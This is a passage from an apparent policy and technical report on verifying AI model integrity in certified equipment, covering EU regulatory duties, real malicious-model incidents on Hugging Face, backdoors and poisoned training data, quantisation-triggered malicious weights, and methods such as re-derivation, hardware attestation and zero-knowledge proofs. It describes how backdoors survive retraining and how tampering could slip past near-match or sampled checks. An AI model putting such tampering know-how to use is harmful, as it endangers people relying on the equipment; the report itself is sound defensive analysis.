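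The standard was in its final vote in early October 2026, so machine builders may have very little time between its publication and the start of the regulation. They also have no European standard for AI under the regulation yet, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body.

### The AI Act's duties on poisoned models and their suppliers

Article 15 of the AI Act is the most explicit binding text on tampering with models. It requires high-risk AI to resist outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data and against attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", such as ResNet50. The provider is the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name.

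The article doesn't specify which measures to take. Checking a signature on ResNet50 and testing the model for hidden behaviour would both count. The words "where appropriate" leave the provider some choice, but the provider of an X-ray program would find it hard to defend doing nothing.

The Act also requires technical documentation, in which the provider must explain how it used, integrated or modified any pretrained systems from third parties. The other binding rules don't require this record of origin. The record doesn't have to contain a hash, so a provider might still enter only "ResNet50". Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

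Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the article in July. It added an explicit reference to AI models and put breaches of this duty on the Act's list of finable offences.

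If a contractor trained the X-ray model, the manufacturer could use this agreement to obtain hashes, training records and warning of changes. The manufacturer would have legal backing that a small shipowner lacks when negotiating with a radar maker.

Article 25 exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model. ResNet50 is a free download that only classifies images, so its publisher is probably exempt. The manufacturer still has to meet Article 15, but without the publisher's help.

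### Later dates and a different route for machinery

The Digital Omnibus also postponed these duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI in critical infrastructure
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices

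A model that controls a safety valve in a waterworks would normally fall under the first date, and the X-ray program under the second. The European Union said the delay was partly because technical standards were late.

Articles 15 and 25 of the AI Act do not apply directly to the safety camera, because the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered ships, aircraft and cars. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant parts of the Act's main technical requirements, which include Article 15 and the rules on technical documentation.

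Article 25 is not on the list. Unless the Commission adds something similar, machine builders will have to negotiate for information about a supplied model, whereas suppliers to medical device makers have a legal duty to provide it. The gap could matter to a small firm that buys its detection software from a much bigger one, though perhaps not to a large robot manufacturer.

The duties for medical devices could shrink too. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, so that manufacturers don't have to repeat work. It can limit Articles 15 and 25, among other provisions. There is a good case for leaving both in place, because EU medical device law doesn't specifically address poisoned pretrained models.

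If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a product, such as the X-ray program, before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The European Union does not say whether retraining counts as a significant change, so a manufacturer that wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to keep an old model even if a new one were better.

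### Third-party components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act covers the safety camera but excludes medical devices, most cars, certified aircraft equipment and marine equipment, which have their own rules.

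The Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, so that the components don't compromise the product's security. This applies even to free and open-source software from people who aren't selling anything. Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the main components.

A manufacturer could use the Act's definitions to argue that due diligence covers the program that runs the model but not the weights. The Act describes software as computer code, and a component has to be software or hardware, but the 25.6 million numbers in ResNet50 are not code in the usual sense. The law's purpose supports covering the weights, because a poisoned model can make the camera unsafe just as malicious code can.

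The Act's integrity requirement avoids this problem. Products must protect stored data, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes and report any corruption, and the weights fall into at least one of those categories.

The AI Act also overlaps with the Cyber Resilience Act. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI product can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act. This could spare the maker of the waterworks controller a second set of tests. It would also make the manufacturer's risk assessment more important, because the Cyber Resilience Act's list of security requirements doesn't specifically mention poisoned pretrained models.

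The table shows the position in December 2026. For voluntary standards, "required" means required of companies that choose to follow them.

| Rule | Status | Weights | Origin | Integrity | Outside developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | In use | Implied, as control data | Required for SOUP, one step back | Implied by version control | Required checks on SOUP |
| US section 524B | In force | Implied | Implied by the bill of materials | Implied | Implied |
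| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| IEC 61508 | In use | Required | Implied | Implied by change control | Required, by one of three routes |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | In use | Implied, as important files | Implied by SM-9 | Required | Required |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Covered | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Required | Absent | Required | Only for those who sell safety components |
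| AI Act, medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | Required | Required, without a hash | Required | Written agreement, with an open-source exemption |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from 11 December 2027 | Required for integrity, unclear for due diligence | Implied by the bill of materials | Required | Required if weights count as software |

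## Which known attacks these measures would stop

Most of these rules let the supplier decide whether to sign a model or investigate its origin. How much that matters depends on what attackers do to models and what goes wrong by accident. Security researchers have found real malware in public models. They have also staged attacks to prove that a weakness exists, but these don't show how often real attacks happen.

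### Malicious code in model files

Many public models use *pickle*, a file format from the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, which a computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker can add other instructions, such as one that gives the attacker control of the computer.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a tool that runs each model in isolation and records what the computer does. Ali and Case tested 145,000 models that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Chinese site ModelScope between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The tool found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and the paper describes two of them as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model of about 300 megabytes, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. It tried to give an attacker control of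 the computer and had 108 downloads in three days. The other gathered information about the computer and sent it to outside servers.

That is about one malicious model in every 2,600 from Hugging Face. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a similar rate, with 23 malicious models among 77,974. Both figures are probably too low. When Ali and Case also ran other scanners on 10,000 of their models, they confirmed eight as malicious, of which their own tool had caught only five. If it missed the same share across all their models, the true total would be about 66 instead of 41, though eight cases are too few for a firm estimate.

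A rule that accepted signatures only from named publishers would have stopped these models. Requiring a signature alone would not have been enough, because the people who uploaded the models could have signed them. An accuracy test would be little use, since the code can run before the test begins.

A registry would depend on its scanners. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. They also raised many false alarms, as 557 of the 565 models they flagged in the 10,000-model sample were harmless. JFrog (2025) found that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but Ali and Case's results also show many false alarms. Registry staff who see this many false alarms may start to ignore the scanners' warnings.

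Running a model in isolation produces fewer false alarms. In a separate test, Ali and Case's tool raised none on 252 harmless models, but it missed 37 of 84 malicious samples, mostly because their code did nothing harmful or failed to run. A registry should ideally use both methods, as the researchers recommend. The median time of 12.3 seconds per model is negligible for a supplier that approves a few models a year.

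### How far a bad model can spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 projects. They then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 of the program files, and none of the patterns included a check of a model's origin.

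These numbers measure how widely models spread, not how many projects attackers have reached. The database comes from the security company Protect AI, and many of its warnings may be false alarms or concern a risky file format. The flagged models include Ultralytics' YOLO11, an object detector with 100 declared derivatives. JFrog's main example of a false alarm is a harmless detector from the same YOLO family. The flagged model used most often is one that Hugging Face made for software testing.

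Still, if a supplier without provenance records learned of a genuinely malicious model, it would have to search by name, as the researchers did, and would miss any renamed copy.

### Weight-only formats

A weight-only format stores numbers and no instructions. The best known is SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. None of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models was in this format. Requiring it would therefore have excluded all of them without anyone having to recognise the malicious code.

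Suppliers can't always get a model in SafeTensors. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. Publishers often keep the pickle file after they add a file in a safer format, so an engineer can still choose the pickle file by mistake.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has also by default limited pickle files to a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that would not load under this restriction. Some software turns the restriction off. The makers of flair, a text-processing library, did so because their own models needed other functions. An equipment supplier could instead reject models that will not load under the restriction, and ordinary ResNet50 weights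 should load without trouble.

Weight-only formats do not protect against code that comes with the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found that every repository in two collections, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, relied on custom code. OpenMMLab mainly holds object detectors and other vision models, the sort a maker of ships' cameras would want. JFrog warns that ONNX, a common exchange format, can carry a backdoor in the layout of the model's calculations. Weight-only formats do not stop poisoned weights either, because these are ordinary numbers and load normally.

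### A fake OpenAI release

An attack in May 2026 shows why the files distributed with a model's weights matter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model under another account. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script downloaded a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The attacker hid the download in a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity.

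The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

Checking for OpenAI's signature would have exposed the copy if OpenAI had signed the original, but checking for any valid signature would not have, because the attacker could have signed as "Open-OSS". A registry could have stopped the copy if its staff had compared the account name with OpenAI's or read the script. Testing might have missed it, since the theft worked only on Windows and many AI developers test on Linux. Ali and Case acknowledge that their tool, which runs on Linux, cannot detect attacks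 that need another operating system.

A stolen login session could also undermine signing. HiddenLayer warns that a thief can use one to get past two-step login, which might be enough to sign models as the victim through Sigstore.

The malware in these cases attacked developers' computers, and none of the researchers describes an attack on a ship, aircraft, car, medical device or industrial machine through its model. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that equipment is safe, because if someone replaced a detector's weights, the owner might never find out unless a technician compared the installed file with the approved one. An attacker who controls a supplier's training computer could also alter the detector before the supplier signs it.

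### Abandoned account names

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an owner deletes an account, somebody else can register that account name and upload a different model at the same address. Programs that request the model by name then receive the new one.

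Researchers tested this attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from deleted accounts. For each service, they claimed an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing their own code and gained access to the computer environment that ran it. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They do not report any criminal use of the method.

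The danger is greatest when an owner moves a model to a new account and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so everything appears to work. If an attacker registers the old account name, the redirection stops and users receive the attacker's model without any error message.

A request for a specific hash would fail instead of returning the wrong model. A signature would help if the recipient already had the original publisher's certificate, but not if the recipient trusted whoever currently held the account name. A supplier with its own copy in a registry would not be affected, and Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping such a copy for sensitive uses.

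Not every model catalogue is a registry in this sense. Google's catalogue marked models with a green tick to show that Google had verified they would run on its service, but the service still fetched the files from Hugging Face by name. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose owners had disappeared, and it now blocks them.

### Attacks on registries and software libraries

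A company's own registry can have weaknesses too. In June 2026 Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that published the work on account names, described an attack that exploited the temporary storage files passed through on their way to Google's model registry. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-2473*, someone with no access to a company's Google Cloud project could run code where the company's models ran. If the company had signed its model before uploading it and checked the signature before loading it, it would have noticed if the file had been replaced. Approval in the registry would not have protected the company, because the file could change after the company sent it.

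The flaw was in Google's software library for using the service. Attackers also compromise libraries and tools deliberately, as they did with the GitHub tool in March 2025 and the Trivy scanner a year later. HiddenLayer found that the fake OpenAI release shared a server with malware linked to a fake JavaScript package, and thinks the same campaign may be behind both.

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a compromised Python package could silently change training data. The supplier would then train a bad model and sign it in good faith, so signing the model can't prevent this attack. To prevent it, the supplier would have to check the hash or signature of each package and keep packages, as well as models, in a controlled store. If a provenance record listed the package versions, the supplier could at least find out which models it had trained with the compromised version.

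### Sabotage by insiders

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a case at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, where an intern sabotaged internal models. This appears to be the same case Maruseac used to argue for signing.

Gan and Ghodsi conclude that companies should check models regularly, ideally before every use. Their method checks models on a graphics processor, where most large models run, up to 269 times faster than their comparison method does on an ordinary processor. If ByteDance had signed each saved copy during training and checked it before continuing, its engineers could have noticed an altered file.

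The method assumes that signers are honest and that nobody has tampered with their computers. An intern with permission to change the training program could produce a bad model that the system would then sign as usual. Testing would catch a large loss of accuracy, and a record of who changed what would help the company find the person responsible.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

The evidence of real poisoning attacks is thin. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, its edition of the eight agencies' guidance, says that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims. It does not name the victims or describe what happened to their models.

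Gan and Ghodsi cite research by Carlini and colleagues on image datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the files. If a domain in the list expires, an attacker can buy it and change what future users download. A hash of each original image would expose the change. But the check would pass if the attacker had tampered with the image before the publisher computed the hash. The eight agencies make the same point about hashes and signatures in general.

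A *backdoor* is a model's hidden reaction to a particular trigger in its input. In an older demonstration that Gan and Ghodsi cite, Gu and colleagues trained a model to mistake stop signs with a certain sticker on them for speed-limit signs. The backdoor remained after the model was retrained for another task, and the trigger lowered the retrained model's accuracy by about 25% on average. A supplier that adapts a poisoned ResNet50 therefore can't rely on its own training to remove the backdoor.

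A backdoored model is the hardest threat for these measures to deal with. It performs well on ordinary images, so it could pass the factory test, with a valid signature and the registry's approval, if none of the test images contained the trigger.

The agencies suggest training several models on different data and comparing their outputs. A poisoned model's output might then differ from the others when the trigger appeared. The agencies accept that this costs more and may not be practical where the risk is low. The expense is easier to justify for a detector that steers a ship. However, if all the models started from the same ResNet50 file, they could share its backdoor.

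### Installing the wrong version

The same controls can catch honest mistakes. Suppose a technician replaces a failed computer and installs version 2.0 of the vessel detector, although the classification society approved version 2.1. The supplier validly signed both versions, so version 2.0 would pass a signature check. To catch the error, the technician would have to compare the file's hash with the one approved for that ship. This comparison would also catch a model meant for a sister ship with different cameras.

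Mistakes can also happen earlier. If a supplier requested PyTorch's default ResNet50 weights and PyTorch changed the default, the supplier's next detector would start from different weights. A test on 100 images could easily miss the difference, but comparing hashes would reveal it immediately.

These studies of attacks do not count such mistakes, so it is hard to say how common they are. But the mistakes need no attacker, and every update is another chance to make one. For equipment updated for decades, they may be a better everyday reason for hash checks than sabotage.

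### Signing a harmful model

A signature can authenticate a harmful model as easily as a good one, as sceptics argue and the backdoor cases show. It might even make matters worse if a surveyor took it as evidence of safety and asked for fewer tests.

Supporters reply that a signature shows who is responsible for a model. This works well for a supplier with a contract and a certificate in the company's name, but a stranger's signature would lead only to a disposable account. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that responsibility becomes hard to determine when many parties contribute to a model. A chain of signatures still narrows the search. If investigators found a backdoor in the finished detector but not in the original ResNet50, they would start with the company that adapted it. That company might be innocent, because a labelling contractor could have supplied poisoned images.

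The other, more persuasive reply is that signed records make recall possible. Nguyen and colleagues found a text-classification model in 449 code projects and 82 online applications, even though security scanners had publicly flagged it. Another 24 models were based on it, and only four of those had moved to SafeTensors. A public warning evidently does not reach everyone who uses a model. If each supplier had signed a record linking its product to the original hash, owners could find the affected products and remove them.

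A recall begins only after somebody discovers the harm, so it comes too late for the first victim but could still protect the other ships with the same detector.

### Threats and measures

In the table, "signature" means a check against a signer the buyer chose in advance, and "registry" means a store that keeps its own copies and tests them before approval.

| Threat | Evidence | Signature | Provenance record | Registry | Behavioural testing |
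|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Real incidents | Stops unknown publishers | Helps find affected products | Stops it if scanning or format rules work | Often catches it if the model runs in isolation |
| Fake copy of a known publisher's model | Real incident | Stops it if the real publisher signs | Can expose a false origin | Stops it if staff check the source | May miss code for another operating system |
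| Reuse of an abandoned account name | Demonstration | Stops it if not tied to the account name | Reveals a changed hash | Stops it for models already stored | Catches obvious changes |
| Interference with a registry upload | Demonstration | Stops it if checked before loading | Reveals a changed hash | Does not stop it | May come too early |
| Compromised software library | Real incidents | Stops it only if it covers libraries | Helps find affected models | Stops it only if it covers libraries | Catches some effects |
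| Insider sabotage during training | Real incident | Helps if each saved copy has one | Helps trace the change | Unlikely to stop it | Catches a large loss of accuracy |
| Poisoned training data | Demonstration; agencies report real cases without details | Catches only later changes | Helps trace the source | Unlikely to stop it | Catches obvious effects |
| Backdoor present before signing | Demonstration | Does not stop it | Helps with recall | Unlikely to stop it | Unlikely to find the trigger |
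| Tampering during quantisation | Described by Liu and Tsai | Does not stop it if the tamperer signs the result | Helps if someone can repeat the conversion | Helps only if it tests the converted file | Catches obvious changes |
| Wrong version installed | Ordinary fault, not counted | Catches it only with the approved hash | Identifies the right version | Helps if someone checks the installed copy | May miss small differences |

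## Whether the signed model is the one the equipment runs

A developer usually signs the full-precision model that training produces. Equipment often runs a quantised or compiled version, which another company may have made. The two files have different hashes, so a shipyard cannot use the developer's signature to check whether the converted file on board came from the signed one.

### How rounding changes the file

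In one common kind of quantisation, the converter replaces each weight with a whole number from −8 to 7 and gives each group of weights a shared scale. Software multiplies each whole number by its group's scale to approximate the original weight.

Suppose four weights in the vessel detector are 0.70, −0.25, 0.12 and 0.33. Two honest conversions might choose slightly different scales:

| Original weight | Whole number at scale 0.1001 | Restored weight | Whole number at scale 0.0999 | Restored weight |
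|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7007 | 7 | 0.6993 |
| −0.25 | −2 | −0.2002 | −3 | −0.2997 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1001 | 1 | 0.0999 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.3003 | 3 | 0.2997 |

The originals take up 16 bytes, and the four whole numbers take up two, plus the space for the scale. Both converted files therefore have different hashes from the signed one. They also differ from each other, because −0.25 lands just above the halfway point between two whole numbers in one conversion and just below it in the other, so it rounds differently. Neither version is noticeably more accurate. A surveyor who compared hashes could not tell an honest conversion from a tampered one.

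The scales can differ because computers can round the same calculation differently. The converter in llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers, searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error. The search involves many multiplications followed by additions. Some processors can combine each pair into one operation that rounds once instead of twice, and a compiler setting called *floating-point contraction* controls whether they do.

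A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. It gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01 if it rounds after the multiplication, and 0.00880 if it rounds only at the end. Real computers keep many more digits, but a tiny difference can still determine which of two almost equally good scales the converter picks.

### How many published conversions an outsider can repeat

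Liu and Tsai examined models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For the other 198, they checked whether the publisher had recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion from the stated inputs and get exactly the same file (re-derivation).

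None of the 198 passed. No publisher had recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the converter. Nineteen had named the llama.cpp release they used. In 148 cases the original weights and any calibration data were available, so only the build record was missing.

The result is partly due to the format, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. It also doesn't mean that nobody could reproduce the files. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce two quantised files from each of four repositories, whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they matched one of the eight files. They then supplied two missing settings:

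- **Floating-point contraction**, which the publisher had not recorded.
- **The precision of each part of the model.** The label on the file suggested a standard four-bit recipe, but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision.

With both settings, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86, the processor type in most desktop computers and servers. On arm64, which is common in phones and embedded devices, they reproduced five. Two of the arm64 failures were harmless because the two processor types differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The remaining file failed on both because an older llama.cpp release had tailored the converter to the publisher's computer, which Liu and Tsai could not identify.

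Calibration caused a further problem. A converter can run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most, then round those more carefully. Liu and Tsai repeated the calibration with the same text and got slightly different results. When they used their own results for the conversion, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights changed. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration results as well as the text.

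The contraction problem is easy to fix. With contraction turned off, x86 and arm64 computers produced identical files in all four formats tested. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, went from 10.744 to 10.750, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In September 2026, a proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open.

### Why a near match is not enough

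A certifier that could not get an exact match might accept a close one. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could then make about two million small, scattered edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the edits would look like ordinary differences between computers.

A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Slightly altering the weights for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the three statistical checks detected the alteration.

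Checking a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. If an attacker has changed *m* of a model's *N* blocks and the certifier re-derives *k* blocks chosen at random, the chance of catching the attacker is at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks, so if the attacker changed 100 of them, the certifier would need to check about 810,000 to be 95% sure of finding one. The vessel detector has only 41.8 million weights, or about 163,000 blocks of the same size, so it would be simpler to repeat the whole conversion.

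### What a signature on the converted file leaves out

A signature on the converted file proves who made it but not that the conversion is faithful, since a company can also sign a version it has tampered with. Re-derivation would expose the tampering if an honest conversion has only one possible result, but it cannot expose a problem that was already in the inputs. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision and maliciously after GGUF quantisation. An honest company would unknowingly produce the malicious file from these weights, and a certifier who repeated the conversion would get the same file and approve it. Re-derivation would also reproduce a backdoor that was in the model before signing, or the effects of calibration data chosen to do harm.

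### What carries over to certified equipment

Liu and Tsai studied language models that people run on their own computers. Their sample included no certified equipment, so their result of zero out of 198 is not evidence of how well equipment suppliers keep records. They also left out conversion methods that run on graphics processors. The contraction setting may not matter for a detector that a supplier converts with a chip maker's tool.

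A converted detector depends on the original weights, the conversion program, the program's settings and any calibration images. If the supplier records only the hash of the original weights, nobody can check the conversion later.

Equipment suppliers have an advantage over people who publish models for strangers, because they control the computers they use. When Liu and Tsai ran the same program repeatedly on the same machine, it produced identical files in all 16 configurations they tried. A supplier that kept an exact copy of its conversion software could probably repeat the conversion in front of a surveyor. With a chip maker's closed tool, the surveyor could confirm that the result matched but could not inspect how the tool produced it.

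### Four ways to link the two files

Liu and Tsai propose that the company converting a model sign a manifest of everything it used: the hash of the original weights, the precision of each part, the calibration results, the build environment, and other files such as settings. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish signed reports of whether their results matched. Anyone relying on those reports would need only one of the checkers to be honest, but would still have to trust the original weights. For ships, the classification society could be the checker, and the supplier could show it the weights in confidence.

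**Hardware attestation.** Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area that even the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the code and data loaded there and signs a report of the hash with a key that can be traced to the chip maker. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that quantises a model inside such an environment, tests it there, and links the tested model's hash to the results. A contractor could use a similar system to prove how it converted a detector without revealing the weights.

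Hardware attestation replaces trust in the contractor with trust in the chip maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence depends on how well the chip maker built the environment. Somebody still has to approve the conversion program, because the attestation report shows only that the program ran, not that it works properly. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) warns that an attacker might also swap the weights after the processor has measured them. The technology isn't ready everywhere, and in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, researchers at Intel list it as a future capability of their system.

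A related method checks the model while it runs. *AttestLLM* (2025) hides a watermark in a quantised language model, and the device stops the model if the watermark is missing. The check made the model about 8% to 9% slower. The watermark also slightly changes the weights, so an equipment supplier would have to add it before the factory test.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out a chain of signed records from the training data to each output. The quantisation record contains hashes of the original model, the converted model and the conversion program, along with the rounding error in each layer. A recipient can reject a model if any layer has an unusually large error.

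A small, targeted edit like the one to the word "hot" could stay within those limits. The record also lacks the calibration results, and an outsider can't rebuild the conversion program from its hash. Sharif cites attacks that appear only after quantisation as a reason for the draft, but malicious weights converted honestly would probably show ordinary errors. The March 2026 version of the draft, an individual submission, expired on 2 October, but Liu and Tsai cite a newer version dated 26 August.

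**Testing the final file on the target hardware.** The supplier can also test the converted model on the computer that will go into the ship, as E22 normally requires for the factory acceptance test. This catches conversions that harm accuracy, whatever the cause, and needs no cooperation from whoever trained the original model. The results depend on which images the tester chooses, and the test would probably miss a hidden trigger. If the equipment compiles the model for its own chip when it first starts, the supplier should test and record the compiled version, because that is what will run.

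| Method | What it proves | Whom one has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list of inputs, with re-derivation | The file is the exact result of the stated conversion | The source of the weights, and at least one checker | Harm already in the weights or calibration data |
| Hardware attestation | An approved program converted the stated inputs | The chip maker, and whoever approved the program | Harm in the inputs, or a swap after measurement |
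| Sharif's quantisation record | A named party states that one file came from the other | The party that signed the record | A false statement, or a small targeted edit |
| Testing on the target hardware | The file behaved acceptably in the tests | The tester, and whoever chose the test data | Behaviour that the tests do not trigger |

For a small detector, testing and re-derivation together would be the most useful combination. The surveyor would watch the test of the converted file, record the file's hash and have the supplier repeat the conversion. Testing checks the model's behaviour, and re-derivation checks that nobody inserted anything during the conversion. Neither needs special hardware or a finished internet standard.

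### Proving which data produced the weights

A certifier might also want proof that the supplier trained the detector on its 50,000 ship images and nothing else. Somebody with the images and settings could in principle repeat the training and compare hashes, but different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so the resulting models and their hashes differ.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. The sum is almost exactly halfway between 23.375 and 23.390625, two neighbouring values that a 16-bit number can store. Adding the numbers in the order given rounds the result up to 23.390625, while adding 10.02 and 0.2 first rounds it down to 23.375. Training involves an enormous number of such sums.

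"Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism" describes a way for an auditor to repeat a training run on a different type of processor and get the same weights. The trainer and auditor both calculate at higher precision than the finished model needs and round the intermediate results. When a result is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the auditor copies that decision. ResNet-50 trained this way on three types of NVIDIA processor had exactly the same weights each time. If an auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, the two can compare hashes saved during training to find where the runs diverged. With 1,024 saved points, this would take about ten comparisons.

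This is the most promising result for the vessel detector, because it worked on the same kind of model. But the auditor needs all the training data and enough computing power to train the model again. If the supplier doesn't want to hand over its images, it could use an arrangement from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats parts of the training.

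Looser comparisons are easier to run but riskier. The earlier method *proof-of-learning* accepted weights that matched only approximately, and other researchers found ways to forge the evidence. *OVIG* (2026) also allows for legitimate differences between processors, but it compares the corrections made to the weights during training instead of the weights themselves.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

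With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a trainer can prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. The trainer fixes its dataset and weights with values similar to hashes, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data without seeing it.

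The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. For logistic regression, a much simpler model than a detector, producing the proof took between 518 and 4,200 times as long as the training. Kaizen, a system for neural networks, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. If each step used 16 images, 50 passes over the supplier's 50,000 ship images would take 156,250 steps. At that speed, the proof would take nearly four and a half years.

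Proving only the adaptation of an existing model is more realistic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point when only a small added part of the model changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also requires the trainer to commit to its data beforehand, so that it can't later claim to have used different data. Both papers mainly concern language models. A supplier that froze most of ResNet50 might benefit from the same approach, but one that retrained every layer would benefit much less.

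*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving a finished model's test performance instead. The trainer first commits to the model. The auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves how well the model performs on it. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. This would suit a supplier that wanted to pass an acceptance test without revealing its weights, but it doesn't show which data the supplier used for training.

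### Recording the training as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the fastest method that covers the training data. The software fingerprints the weights and data at every training step, and repeats a random sample of steps to check that the trainer did what it declared. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

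Checking only 1% of training steps, the software almost always detected that the trainer had added, removed or replaced enough data to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly through the training, and an attacker who could fit the poisoned data into a few steps would be much harder to catch. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, a trainer who tampers with 300 steps has about a 95% chance of getting caught, compared with 1% for a trainer who tampers with only one.

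The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. A certifier might accept that assumption for a supplier it already inspects, but less readily for one it does not know.

Even a perfect proof would show only which data the trainer used, not whether a labelling contractor had poisoned it.

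These methods also require the trainer to keep records during training, or at least to still have the data and settings afterwards. Statistical tests can look for traces of particular data in a model, but Liu and Sharma found that the one they compared with their own method could not reliably detect undeclared additions. If the publisher of public ResNet50 weights kept no such records, a supplier can prove what it did after downloading them but has to rely on the publisher's account of the original training.

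## What a requirement would ask of equipment in service

A supplier signs and tests a model ashore, with good computers and a reliable connection. The ship that receives it may sail for 25 years or more, often out of contact and with its original computers. To be useful at sea, a requirement would have to work under those conditions too.

### How long a check takes

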